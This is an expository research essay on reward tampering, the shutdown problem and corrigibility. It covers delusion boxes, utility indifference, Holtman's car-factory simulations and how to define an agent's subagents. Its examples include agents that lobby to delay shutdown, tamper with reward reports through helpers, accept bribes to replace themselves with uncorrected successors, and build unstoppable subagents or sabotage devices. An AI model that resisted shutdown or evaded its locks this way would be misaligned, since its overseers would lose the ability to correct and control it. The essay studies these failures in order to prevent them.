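Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent that the agent can program to alter its own observations. They first assume that the agent cannot modify its code, which amounts to a lock on the whole program. A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For an r of 0.5, this is two thirds.

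An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box if that goal is to observe certain things. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which will not use the box consistently because false observations of its own making would teach it little about the rest of the world.

Goal preservation does not prevent this. The realistic chess agent refuses to rewrite its utility function, but that function is just the reward it receives, so the agent could still gain by making the chess program report victories it had not won. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 16 does not cover this.

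Such an agent may even protect its lock. Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. Designers who inspected it would find the locked component intact and the agent working hard to protect it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* by asking what an agent can learn from its rewards. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what pleased them. One hypothesis is that sending the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can refute this. An agent that acts on this hypothesis has an incentive to take control of how its reward arrives.

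#### Using a helper

Neither argument requires a second agent, but an agent might need one if its designers also prevented it from tampering with its own sensors. Suppose the warehouse program cannot alter the system that reports injuries. It could build a helper that controls which reports reach the program. The injury term would still be in place, and the program would still compute it correctly from the reports it received.

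In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. This definition covers this case because the agent does not have to cause the event directly. A causal path from the agent's decision through a helper and the injury reports to the reward counts as much as a path without the helper. Locking the reward function does not block either path.

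A helper with an exact copy of the locked injury term could still filter the reports, if it too valued only the number that the term produced. Requiring every successor to keep the locked component would therefore not be enough to prevent the filtering.

Designers could write the utility function so that it takes the agent's own actions into account. Everitt and colleagues mention this in their 2016 paper as a way to stop an agent from manipulating its reward signal. But a function that penalised the agent for interfering with reports would not penalise it for what a helper did, because those actions are not the agent's own. It might penalise the agent for building the helper, if the designers had thought of that. Armstrong found the same weakness in agent-relative impact penalties.

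A better remedy is to give the agent a goal about the world. In his talk, Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. A robot whose goal is to maximize the number in the register can increase it without playing, but one whose goal is to win games gains nothing from a false count. The second robot would want accurate information, and Omohundro expected most advanced systems to protect both their goals and their measurements from corruption. An agent's motive to control its inputs therefore depends on whether it values the signal or what the signal is supposed to measure.

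### Reward in training and the goal that results

An agent's designers may not be able to decide which of these it values. In 2022, Turner argued that an agent trained with deep reinforcement learning need not adopt reward as its goal. On this view, reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the result depends on what the agent was doing and thinking when the reward came.

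In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has made it want the button pressed. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing buttons, and its future self would neglect the rubbish. This is Omohundro's argument again, except that the robot protects a goal it has learned, which may differ from the reward function.

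The argument was mainly about training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. It does not cover designs that explicitly plan for maximum reward, and Turner accepts that one such design, AIXI, would seize control of its reward. He has also become less confident that the argument applies to language models, because their earlier training data includes text about reward, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward itself. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from gaming a task's specification, which he says models often do, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program.

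If Turner is right, a lock on the reward signal is useful during training because it protects the feedback that shapes the agent, and a corrupted signal would strengthen the wrong behaviour. But the lock doesn't determine which goal the agent learns from correct feedback. The warehouse program might learn to avoid hurting people, or it might learn to avoid collisions that the cameras can see. If the cameras recorded every injury during training, both habits could earn the same reward. Once training stops, the signal no longer shapes the program, so protecting it doesn't control what the program does next.

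An agent that doesn't value reward also has less reason to evade the lock in some of the ways described above. It would gain nothing from false injury reports and wouldn't care whether a copy received high reward. But the goal it actually pursues may not include the locked injury term. It would want its successors to share that goal, so it might build them without the term even if it had no wish to escape the lock.

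Continued training with an accurate signal could give the agent another motive, because each reward may move its goal away from what it now wants. Quintin Pope, a colleague of Turner's, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. If a lock kept the agent from the button, it could try to preserve its current goal by building a successor that nobody was training.

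## Shutdown goals as a tested case of a protected reward component

Reward locks are hypothetical, but researchers have studied a similar mechanism for over a decade. Designers give an agent an ordinary goal, such as making cars, and add a component that makes it shut down when someone presses a button. The component must carry over to whatever the agent later builds, because shutting down the agent protects nobody if machines it programmed earlier keep running. But the ordinary goal gives the agent a reason to remove the component, since it can't make cars after it shuts down.

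### The five desiderata

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. They studied shutdown as a crude but simple form of correction. In their model, the programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards the agent for stopping. The problem is to combine the two into a single function that meets five desiderata:

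1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Without the fourth desideratum, an agent could obey its own shutdown button perfectly while a subagent with no button continued the agent's work. Lacking a motive to evade shutdown is not enough to meet this requirement. Making a subagent obedient usually takes time and effort, so the agent must care enough about obedience to give up something for it.

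Soares and colleagues did not know how much an agent should give up to preserve its ability to shut down. An agent willing to give up anything might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. But an agent that simply maximised U_N would give up nothing to preserve this ability, so the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict.

Some later definitions of the problem are narrower. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper's own version drops the ban on causing the press, because it might be good for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe to encourage people to stop it. Neither version explicitly mentions subagents.

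### Utility indifference

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N until someone presses the button, and then give the agent a fixed score for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if this score is too low, or to cause it if the score is too high. No fixed score stays right for long, because the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery, for example, it has more to lose from shutdown.

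*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong proposed, adjusts the score as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if someone does, where

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Both expectations depend on what the agent has done so far. The first compensates the agent for the normal utility it would have received if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give anything up to bring about either outcome.

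This cancellation also removes the agent's reason to build obedient subagents. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and must write software for its heavy machinery. It could program the machinery to halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this takes an extra hour and lowers the agent's normal utility from 100 to 99, while machinery that kept running after a press would have a shutdown utility of −1,000.

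| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction, f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because this gives it a utility of 100 instead of 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Lowering the shutdown utility further would change nothing, since f would grow by the same amount. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent always prefers the action with the higher normal utility, no matter how small the advantage or how much the action damages shutdown.

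Nothing in this model can alter the agent's own utility function, so the function is in effect completely locked. The agent still builds machines that ignore the shutdown button whenever they are easier to build. It isn't trying to escape the button, and it would write obedient software if that were quicker. But it will not make even the smallest extra effort to pass the shutdown component on.

Armstrong's version of the technique avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles. The version they analysed has a similar fault. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction then gives the agent 10 after tails as well,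 raising its expected utility to 10. The agent therefore has a motive to have itself shut down after any bad news.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a related problem in an even simpler version, in which the compensation equals what the agent would expect once it had reached a state where the button matters. The agent may still do better by avoiding such states, or by turning itself into an agent without a shutdown button. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

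### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a revised form of indifference in a simulated car factory. In each of 25 time steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. An electric car always earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 at first, but the people in the simulation gradually turn against petrol cars and press a button at the end of step 6. After that, each new petrol car earns −2. "Shutdown" here means only that the agent stops making petrol cars.

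The agent can also lobby during a step, which moves the press earlier or later but reduces that step's output to nine petrol cars. Holtman varied how far each act of lobbying moves the press and used 0.6 of a step as the standard setting. The agent predicts the factory's future perfectly, without learning, and picks the plan with the highest discounted reward, with γ at 0.9.

Without correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. If each act of lobbying delayed the press by five steps, the agent lobbied every few steps and people never pressed the button. Changing the reward for electric cars after the press produced the pattern Soares and colleagues had predicted. The agent did not lobby when the reward was 2 per car. It lobbied for a later press when the reward was lower and for an earlier press when it was higher.

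Holtman's correction pays the agent a one-off sum when someone presses the button:

f = V_N − V_S

V_N is the reward an agent with the normal reward function could expect from that moment on, and V_S is the same quantity for an agent with the shutdown reward function. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, then electric cars, and never lobbied at any setting tested.

The formula resembles the earlier one, but it calculates forward from the moment of the press. The version by Soares and colleagues starts with the action before the press and calculates what to expect from it if nobody presses. Holtman simulated that version too, and the agent still lobbied. Because it could foresee the press with certainty, the probability that nobody pressed was zero and the expectation was undefined. The simulated agent also took a gamble like the coin gamble when the chance of winning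 was as low as 30%, while Holtman's corrected agent took it only when the chance was at least 50%.

Indifference made the corrected agent short-sighted in one respect, because before the press it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. When Holtman let it interrupt production in step 6 to install a faster petrol line, it did so, although it could foresee that people would press the button before it used the line.

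### Changes to the agent's own reward function

Soares and colleagues treated the utility function as something outside the world that nothing could damage. Holtman thinks this partly explains their negative result, because an agent has no reason to protect a function that is already safe. In his model, the reward function is part of the world and the agent can rewrite it. The agent is "realistic" in Everitt and colleagues' sense, so it generally has a reason to keep its goal.

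In step 3, Holtman gave the agent the option of changing one number in its reward function while building the usual ten petrol cars. In one set of runs, that number was the normal reward for an electric car, which starts at 1. The agent was indifferent to new values of 0.5 and 1.5, since it would have kept building petrol cars, which still earned more reward. It refused values of 2 and above, which could have led it to build electric cars before the stop button was pressed.

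The other runs tested changes to the component that the designers need to protect, the reward of −2 for a petrol car after the press. The agent refused to raise it to 1 or more. But it was indifferent to raising it to 0.5, because electric cars would still give more reward and it would still switch to them. The agent protects the shutdown component only as far as it affects what the agent does after the press.

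The agent has an incentive to protect this component, even though the correction is supposed to make it indifferent to the press, because V_S always describes an agent with the original shutdown reward. Suppose that V_N is 120 and V_S is 50 at the moment of the press. If the agent has left its shutdown reward alone, it will earn 50 from then on, and its total is 50 + 120 − 50 = 120. If it has rewritten the shutdown reward so that its later behaviour earns only 30 by the original standard, V_S is still 50, and its total is 30 + 120 − 50 = 100. Holtman proved that the agent has this incentive whenever there is some chance of a press.

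#### The bribe

The incentive to protect the reward function can be weak. In another simulation, a character called the Bribal Cat appeared just before step 3 and offered the agent free petrol cars if it would replace itself with a successor that lacked the correction. When Holtman raised the offer two cars at a time, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. Its successor then lobbied to delay the button press, as the uncorrected agent had.

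Six cars were enough because such a successor does little harm by the agent's own reward function. The timing of the press makes no difference to that function. The successor's only fault is that it builds nine cars instead of ten whenever it lobbies, and the free cars make up for the loss. The designers added the correction to stop lobbying, but the agent's reward function counts lobbying as bad only because it reduces output.

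With some settings, the agent prepared for the bribe. During the first two steps, it lobbied for an earlier press so that its successor would take over in a situation where its behaviour scored well under the original function.

Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Each car gives a reward of 2, so the penalty cancels the reward from 5,000 cars. It raised the number of cars the agent required by exactly that amount, but the agent still accepted a large enough offer.

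A larger penalty would make the agent even less willing to let its reward function change, but Holtman warns that it would create other problems. The agent might devote many resources to protecting its reward function from very unlikely accidents, such as a meteorite strike. It would also be easy to blackmail. Two petrol cars are worth 4, so with a penalty of 10,000 the agent should hand them over to avert even a 0.04% chance that someone will alter its function. And the penalty applies only when the agent's own reward function changes, so the agent could build a separate machine with a different function without being penalized.

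### Stoppable and unstoppable subagents

Holtman also let the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that could make only petrol cars. The agent could choose a subagent that would stop on its signal or one that would ignore all signals. Both took the same resources to build.

He offered this choice to four types of agent. The first had no correction, the second had the full correction, and the third had only 90% of the correction, which lets it take some account of what happens after the press. The fourth had the full correction plus a penalty of 10,000, which applies whenever an agent with the shutdown reward function could expect less than 5 from the present state.

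| Type of agent | Does it lobby to delay the press? | Which subagent does it build? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | Stoppable |
| Full correction | No | Either |
| Full correction and additional penalty | No | Stoppable |
| 90% of the correction | A little | Stoppable |

The uncorrected agent resists the button but builds the safer subagent, because it takes full account of what will happen after the press, when every petrol car from the second line will reduce its reward by 2. The fully corrected agent is indifferent to which subagent it builds, even though it protects its own shutdown reward.

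The difference comes from whether V_S changes. If the unstoppable line reduces what the agent can earn after the press from 50 to 10, V_S also falls to 10, because an agent with the original shutdown reward would face the same line. The total is 10 + 120 − 10 = 120, the same as with a stoppable line. The correction cancels the loss because the subagent is part of the world that V_S describes. When the agent rewrites its own function instead, V_S stays the same and the loss lowers the total. With equal building costs the agent is indifferent between the two lines, and it would choose the unstoppable one if that were even slightly cheaper.

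Holtman had introduced the additional penalty for a different purpose. In an earlier run, the agent would lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it gave up one car in step 3. The corrected agent did not give up the car, and it was idle from step 10 on. Holtman therefore proposed a sixth desideratum, that an agent should maintain the equipment it needs for minimally successful shutdown. The penalty made the agent give up the car, and it also led the agent to choose the stoppable subagent.

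Because the penalty depends on a threshold, it allows some disobedience. Suppose an unstoppable line built only one petrol car per step. The main line could still build ten electric cars, so the factory would earn 10 − 2 = 8 per step after the press. That is above the threshold of 5, so the penalty would not apply, and the agent would again have no reason to make the line stoppable.

#### The engine subagent

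A larger gap appears when the subagent does only part of the work. Holtman describes a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The shutdown reward counts only finished cars, so the subagent could keep making engines for ever after the button press without lowering that reward. So none of the four agents has a reason to make it stoppable.

Holtman expects that advanced agents would usually make such subagents stoppable for their own purposes. An agent in an unpredictable world can't be sure which subgoals it will need later, so it benefits from subagents it can stop and redirect. He suggests that society could also arrange for components with built-in stop functions to be cheaper than others. He also considers rewriting the shutdown reward to penalise unstoppable subagents, but a designer would first have to define which subagents the agent had created.

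The agent's own need for flexibility is a weak basis for shutdown, because it would not apply to a subagent whose work the agent was sure it would always need. Even a stoppable engine subagent might keep running, because after the button is pressed the agent follows the shutdown reward, which gives it no reason to send the stop signal. Holtman's answer is to use the button for updates instead of a full shutdown. People could then give the agent a new reward function that mentions the engines directly. This would work only if the subagent could still be stopped.

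### The conditions of Holtman's proof

Holtman proved that the corrected agent behaves exactly like an agent with the normal reward function before the press, and exactly like one with the shutdown reward function afterwards. (The normal reward function here includes the additional penalty.) The proof has three conditions:

- The best action open to the agent always leaves its reward function intact.
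- The rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent has.
- The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever of these reward functions the agent has.

The first condition rules out the bribe and what Holtman calls the Unstoppable Weasel, an animal that chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does. He concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world.

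If the third condition fails, the agent has a reason to build a sabotage device. The device disrupts electric car production if it detects that the agent has only the shutdown reward function. It never goes off, because that function is only part of the real agent's reward function. But V_S describes an agent that has only the shutdown function, so the device lowers V_S and thereby raises the reward the real agent receives at the button press. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press to collect this reward sooner. Holtman prevented this with an improved correction that needs only a version of the first condition.

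The proof directly establishes the first and fifth desiderata. For the second and third, Holtman relies on engineers to ensure that pressing or disabling the button leaves the agent worse off, because the agent would disable it to gain even one extra car. For the fourth, he proved that the agent has an incentive to keep the shutdown reward when it modifies itself, and showed in simulation that it makes the second petrol line stoppable. He assumes that the agent's need for flexibility will be enough to make it keep subagents that do only part of the work stoppable too.

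The simulations have narrower uses than the proof. They can reveal an incentive a designer has overlooked, since a perfect planner will exploit any available option that increases its reward. They also reproduced failures that Soares and colleagues derived on paper, which is some evidence that the code works. But Holtman chose the few actions available in each run and assumed that the agent's sensors count cars correctly. The results don't show whether a trained agent with imperfect foresight would find the same plans, or what an agent would do with options he didn't include.

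### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, trace the subagent problem to how an agent plans under utility indifference. The agent looks for the plan with the best normal reward, assuming that no shutdown request will arrive. It therefore doesn't prepare for a request, and may build subagents that nobody can stop.

They describe an alternative called *causal indifference*, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

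E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S is the shutdown reward. The "do" means that the agent imagines someone setting the request from outside, regardless of anything the agent has done. It evaluates each plan in a world with a request and in a world without one. Because it treats its own actions as having no effect on which world it is in, it gains nothing by influencing the request.

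In the construction example, obedient machinery now scores 99 + 0 = 99 and disobedient machinery scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent spends the extra hour. Holtman's 90% correction also made the agent take shutdown into account, but it left a small difference between being stopped and carrying on, so the agent still lobbied a little. Causal indifference avoids this lobbying. However, the agent no longer plans exactly like a maximiser of normal utility before the button is pressed, so it departs from the fifth desideratum as Soares and colleagues interpreted it.

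The shutdown penalty has to be large enough. Carey and Everitt set the shutdown reward to −k if the system fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. Their proof uses a k greater than twice the largest normal reward divided by the probability of failure. If the largest normal reward is 100 and a subagent would ignore 1% of shutdown requests, k has to be above 20,000.

Their formal model also closes the engine gap, but only through how it defines shutdown. It treats the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate variables, and counts shutdown as complete only when the agent and any subagents have stopped. An agent that obeys the request while its engine subagent keeps running has therefore failed to shut down. A designer would still need a way to measure in practice whether they have all stopped, and Carey and Everitt note that researchers have given little attention to what shutdown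 means for a system that has outsourced its work.

Causal indifference doesn't protect the person who makes the shutdown request from manipulation. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent can get more reward by manipulating its user, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown that they want. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the user, who ends up worse off on average than if the agent had shut down. For their guarantee, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an indifferent agent leaves its user able to recognise when shutdown is needed.

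### Subagents in more recent designs

Later designs often need a separate argument for subagents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls the fourth desideratum "corrigible progeny" and leaves it out of its first theorem, which covers a single round of interaction. A later theorem extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents over many steps. If the agent has learned its safety terms imperfectly, this theorem only limits the probability of a violation.

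*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a method that rewards an agent for each action according to how well the action would serve its original goal if the agent could refuse all updates without penalty, and adds a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent gains nothing by blocking an update in advance, because its reward is already calculated as if it could refuse, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. The basic method meets every desideratum except the fourth, which requires an extension.

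The extension uses the idea of a *recursively corrigible* goal. Such a goal is corrigible, and any agents it gives the agent that has it a reason to create must also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition refers to itself because an agent could otherwise build a subagent that obeys the button, and that subagent could build another that doesn't. To apply the definition, Hudson assumes for now that there is a known set of actions that create agents without such goals.

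## When a created agent counts as separate from its maker

Hudson assumes that the set of agent-creating actions is known, and so does not address the hard question of what belongs to the constrained agent. A penalty on an agent's abilities needs a rule for this to determine whose abilities count, and a lock on an agent's reward needs one to determine which systems must keep the locked component.

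Standard theory offers no such rule because it assumes the boundary from the start. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment and able to act on it from outside. A real agent is a physical part of the world. Holtman built this into the model behind the car factory, which treats the agent, its subagents, the people and the weather as physical processes of the same kind and marks no boundary between the agent and its creations. An action in this model is a set of commands to any device or subagent that might exist. The model doesn't even assume that the agent can distinguish a machine it controls with digital commands from a person it controls with messages over the internet.

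### Four rules and five cases

A created system could count as part of its maker because it has the same body or code, because the maker caused it to exist, because the maker can command it, or because it has the same goal. Five cases show how far these rules disagree:

- In place of a subagent, the maker sends Armstrong's boulder rolling past the red button and onto the blue one.
- A robot with a fixed program takes the same path as the boulder.
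- A child breaks a vase.
- An agent starts and subsidises a hobby club, where people have fun building petrol engines that go into the agent's cars. This example is Holtman's.
- The warehouse program copies itself without the injury term, then shuts down and leaves the copy in charge.

| Case | Same body or code? | Did the agent make it? | Can the agent command it? | Same goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
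| Boulder | No | It set the boulder rolling | Not once it is rolling | It has no goal |
| Robot with a fixed program | No | Yes | No | Only if the program includes it |
| Child (with the parents as the agent) | No | Yes | Partly, depending on age | Mostly not |
| Hobby club | No | Yes | Partly, through the subsidy | Partly |
| Edited copy | Nearly | Yes | No, the original has stopped | All but the deleted term |

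Neither Armstrong nor Holtman sets out these rules, and the answers are inferences from the cases.

Body and code are the easiest to check, but a rule based on them excludes every separate machine, and Armstrong's maker exploits that gap. The rule also fails for the edited copy. If the warehouse program has a million lines and the injury term is 40 of them, the copy has 99.996% of the original code but lacks the only part that the designers locked.

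A rule based on causal origin covers all five cases, but it is too broad. The agent also causes its customers to drive its cars, and few people would count those journeys as the agent's actions. Holtman's club raises the same problem. If someone presses the stop button, the agent will probably end the club's subsidy, but Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club. If it does, must it also stop members who want to start another club with their own money?

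Holtman suggests enforcing a clear separation between different spheres, perhaps starting from property rights. Stopping could then mean minimising basic physical quantities, such as motion, in the parts of the world that the agent owns. The agent would have to stop its engine line but could leave alone a club in a member's garage. However, if the agent gave the members the engine line just before the button press, a rule based on ownership alone would let the line keep running.

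#### The child and the vase

A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* used the example of Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, to argue that a robust impact measure needs details of the environment, just as people need them to decide who is responsible for a broken vase. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring in impact measurement. He thought there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments, and he had written the series Reframing Impact to explain why he considers the conceptual solution quite simple.

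Turner's reply is convincing on blame. The "twenty billion questions" measure registers a broken vase whether the agent, a robot or Carl broke it, so no one has to assign blame. But AUP contains a maximum over one agent's policies, and someone has to decide what that agent can do. A measure of what Alice could attain has to include what Carl can reach if he does whatever she asks, but not if he ignores her. The measure therefore depends on where the boundary of an agent lies, and simple measures can get that wrong. The gridworlds in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP don't settle the question, because the agent there could not build another agent.

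### A causal test for agents

Armstrong saw no clear difference between the boulder and a robot with a fixed program, but a reliable test for agency might separate them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) say that determining whether a system has agency is notoriously difficult. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle about which principles determine whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency.

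In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system counts as an agent if it would change its rule for choosing actions if those actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

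The same experiments can reveal an agent's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. It still adapts to changes in the cheese's location as long as its choice matters, so the cheese is its goal and its position is only a means of getting it.

Suppose someone swaps the red and blue buttons. A robot that plans its route would change direction. The boulder would roll on as before, and a robot programmed to go straight ahead would also keep going, even if someone told it about the swap. The test therefore groups the fixed-path robot with the boulder and separates both from the planning robot, which supports Armstrong's comparison. But a penalty covering only the agents this test identifies would give the maker a reason to build machines that can't adapt.

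Kenton and colleagues partly close this gap by considering how a system came to exist. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The thermostat together with its creation process therefore counts as an agent. They treat a trained reinforcement-learning policy the same way, because it stops adapting once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

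Applying this to the boulder suggests a narrower version of the rule about causal origin, though Kenton and colleagues don't propose it for this purpose. A system would belong to its maker if the maker would have made it differently had its effects been different. The maker would have aimed the boulder elsewhere if the buttons had been swapped, so the boulder belongs to its maker. Parents don't design a child around its effect on vases, so the child doesn't belong to them in this sense. The hobby club falls in between, because the agent founded it to get engines but the members adapt to events for their own reasons.

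Even this rule wouldn't repair the penalty, because it attributes the boulder's path to the maker but the boulder still can't take any other path. Armstrong notes that the maker could have programmed its subagent to turn south. But the maker can no longer do that, and attainable utility counts only what an agent could do from now on.

#### Counting the agents

Kenton and colleagues' method also groups decisions by agent, by tracing which decisions respond to which goals. It fails when two agents have the same goal. In one example, a person and a robot both act to satisfy the person's preferences, and the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it.

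Mistaking agents that share a goal for a single agent would sometimes be useful for an impact penalty. If a maker and its subagent both pursue the blue button, the penalty would cover what the pair could attain, as the designers want. But the same mistake would merge the agent with any person who shared its goal, so the penalty would count that person's abilities too.

A maker could also avoid being merged with its subagent by giving it a different goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which a "critic" estimates the reward from each action and an "actor" picks the action with the highest estimate. The actor's goal is a high estimate, and the critic's is an accurate one. Their method finds two agents, although the system as a whole pursues reward. If the modeller leaves out some variables, the same system correctly appears as one agent. Kenton expected that leaving out variables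 would usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not how many agents it contains, as he wrote in the discussion of the forum post that introduced the work, zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022).

Ryan Carey objected that the test works only once someone has decided which parts of a physical system count as its policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He wanted to develop a separate idea of "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. That distinction would help with Armstrong's problem, since a proper agent can find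 new routes after its maker has stopped acting. Everitt described his thoughts on proper agents as half-developed.

### Giving up control

Armstrong's own analysis depends on control, which is easier to test than agency. He argues that if the maker has total control over its subagent, the subagent's actions are really the maker's actions. The calculation of what the maker could attain then includes those actions, so the penalty covers the subagent without anyone having to identify it. A maker that wants to evade a limit on its power therefore has to give up some control over what it builds.

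Holtman's argument about flexibility supports the opposite conclusion. An agent that wants to be able to redirect its subagents, even if the controls take extra resources, would be reluctant to release anything it could not call back.

The maker prefers to give up control of a subagent when the weighted penalty for keeping control exceeds the expected value of keeping it. In the button world, a subagent standing next to the red button adds 0.47 to its maker's penalty for that turn if it would obey an order to press the button. If there is a 20% chance that the maker will later want to redirect the subagent, and redirecting it would then be worth 0.5, the expected value of keeping control is 0.1. The maker therefore prefers to give up control if the penalty's weight, ω, is above about 0.21. With a 90% chance, the expected value is 0.45 and the threshold rises to 0.96. Designers who raise ω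 to make the agent more cautious would also strengthen its motive to give up control of its subagents.

The maker may be able to give up some control over the subagent and keep the rest. It needs to give up control only over the auxiliary goals, while Holtman's argument concerns control over the maker's own projects. For example, a subagent could obey every order except an order to press the red button. This exception is easy to write for one auxiliary goal, but with hundreds of them, almost any useful order might help with at least one. A penalty that also counts losses makes the exceptions harder to write, because the maker then benefits from some obedience.

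Holtman's simulations provide no evidence about how strong the incentive to stay flexible is, because the simulated agent foresees everything in its factory and is never unsure what it will want later. The incentive is plausible for an agent with no impact penalty, but an agent with such a penalty has a reason to accept less flexibility.

### Trusting a successor

Once the maker has given up control, it cannot correct its subagent's mistakes, so it needs to know beforehand what the subagent will do. A boulder is easy to predict and a short program is fairly easy, but a subagent more intelligent than its maker is harder to predict.

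Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract of their paper, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), sets out what they call the Vingean principle. An agent must reason about smarter successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. A chess player, for example, can expect a stronger program to win without being able to predict its moves. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of an agent as an expected utility maximiser fails to reflect this principle, so they review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

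#### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The new agents may then do the same, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward version runs into a difficulty they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the maker takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, and wants to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. The maker cannot list the successor's future actions and knows only that the successor will have proved each one safe. To approve the successor, the maker must therefore be able to infer that an action is safe from the existence of a proof that it is safe. In other words, it must prove that its own system of reasoning never proves anything false.

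Löb's theorem rules this out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts the result simply: if a proof system trusts itself about a statement, it can immediately prove that statement. Let T be the proof system and φ be any statement, such as "this plan injures nobody". Now let ψ be the sentence "if T proves ψ, then φ", which refers to itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proved ψ, it could also prove that it had proved ψ. Combining the two, it would prove φ.
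2. T can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. Suppose T trusts itself about φ, which means that it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with the previous line, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is ψ, so T has now proved ψ. By the first step, it also proves φ.

The argument doesn't depend on whether φ is true, so a system that trusted itself about every statement would prove both that the plan injures nobody and that it injures somebody. A consistent maker therefore can't give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

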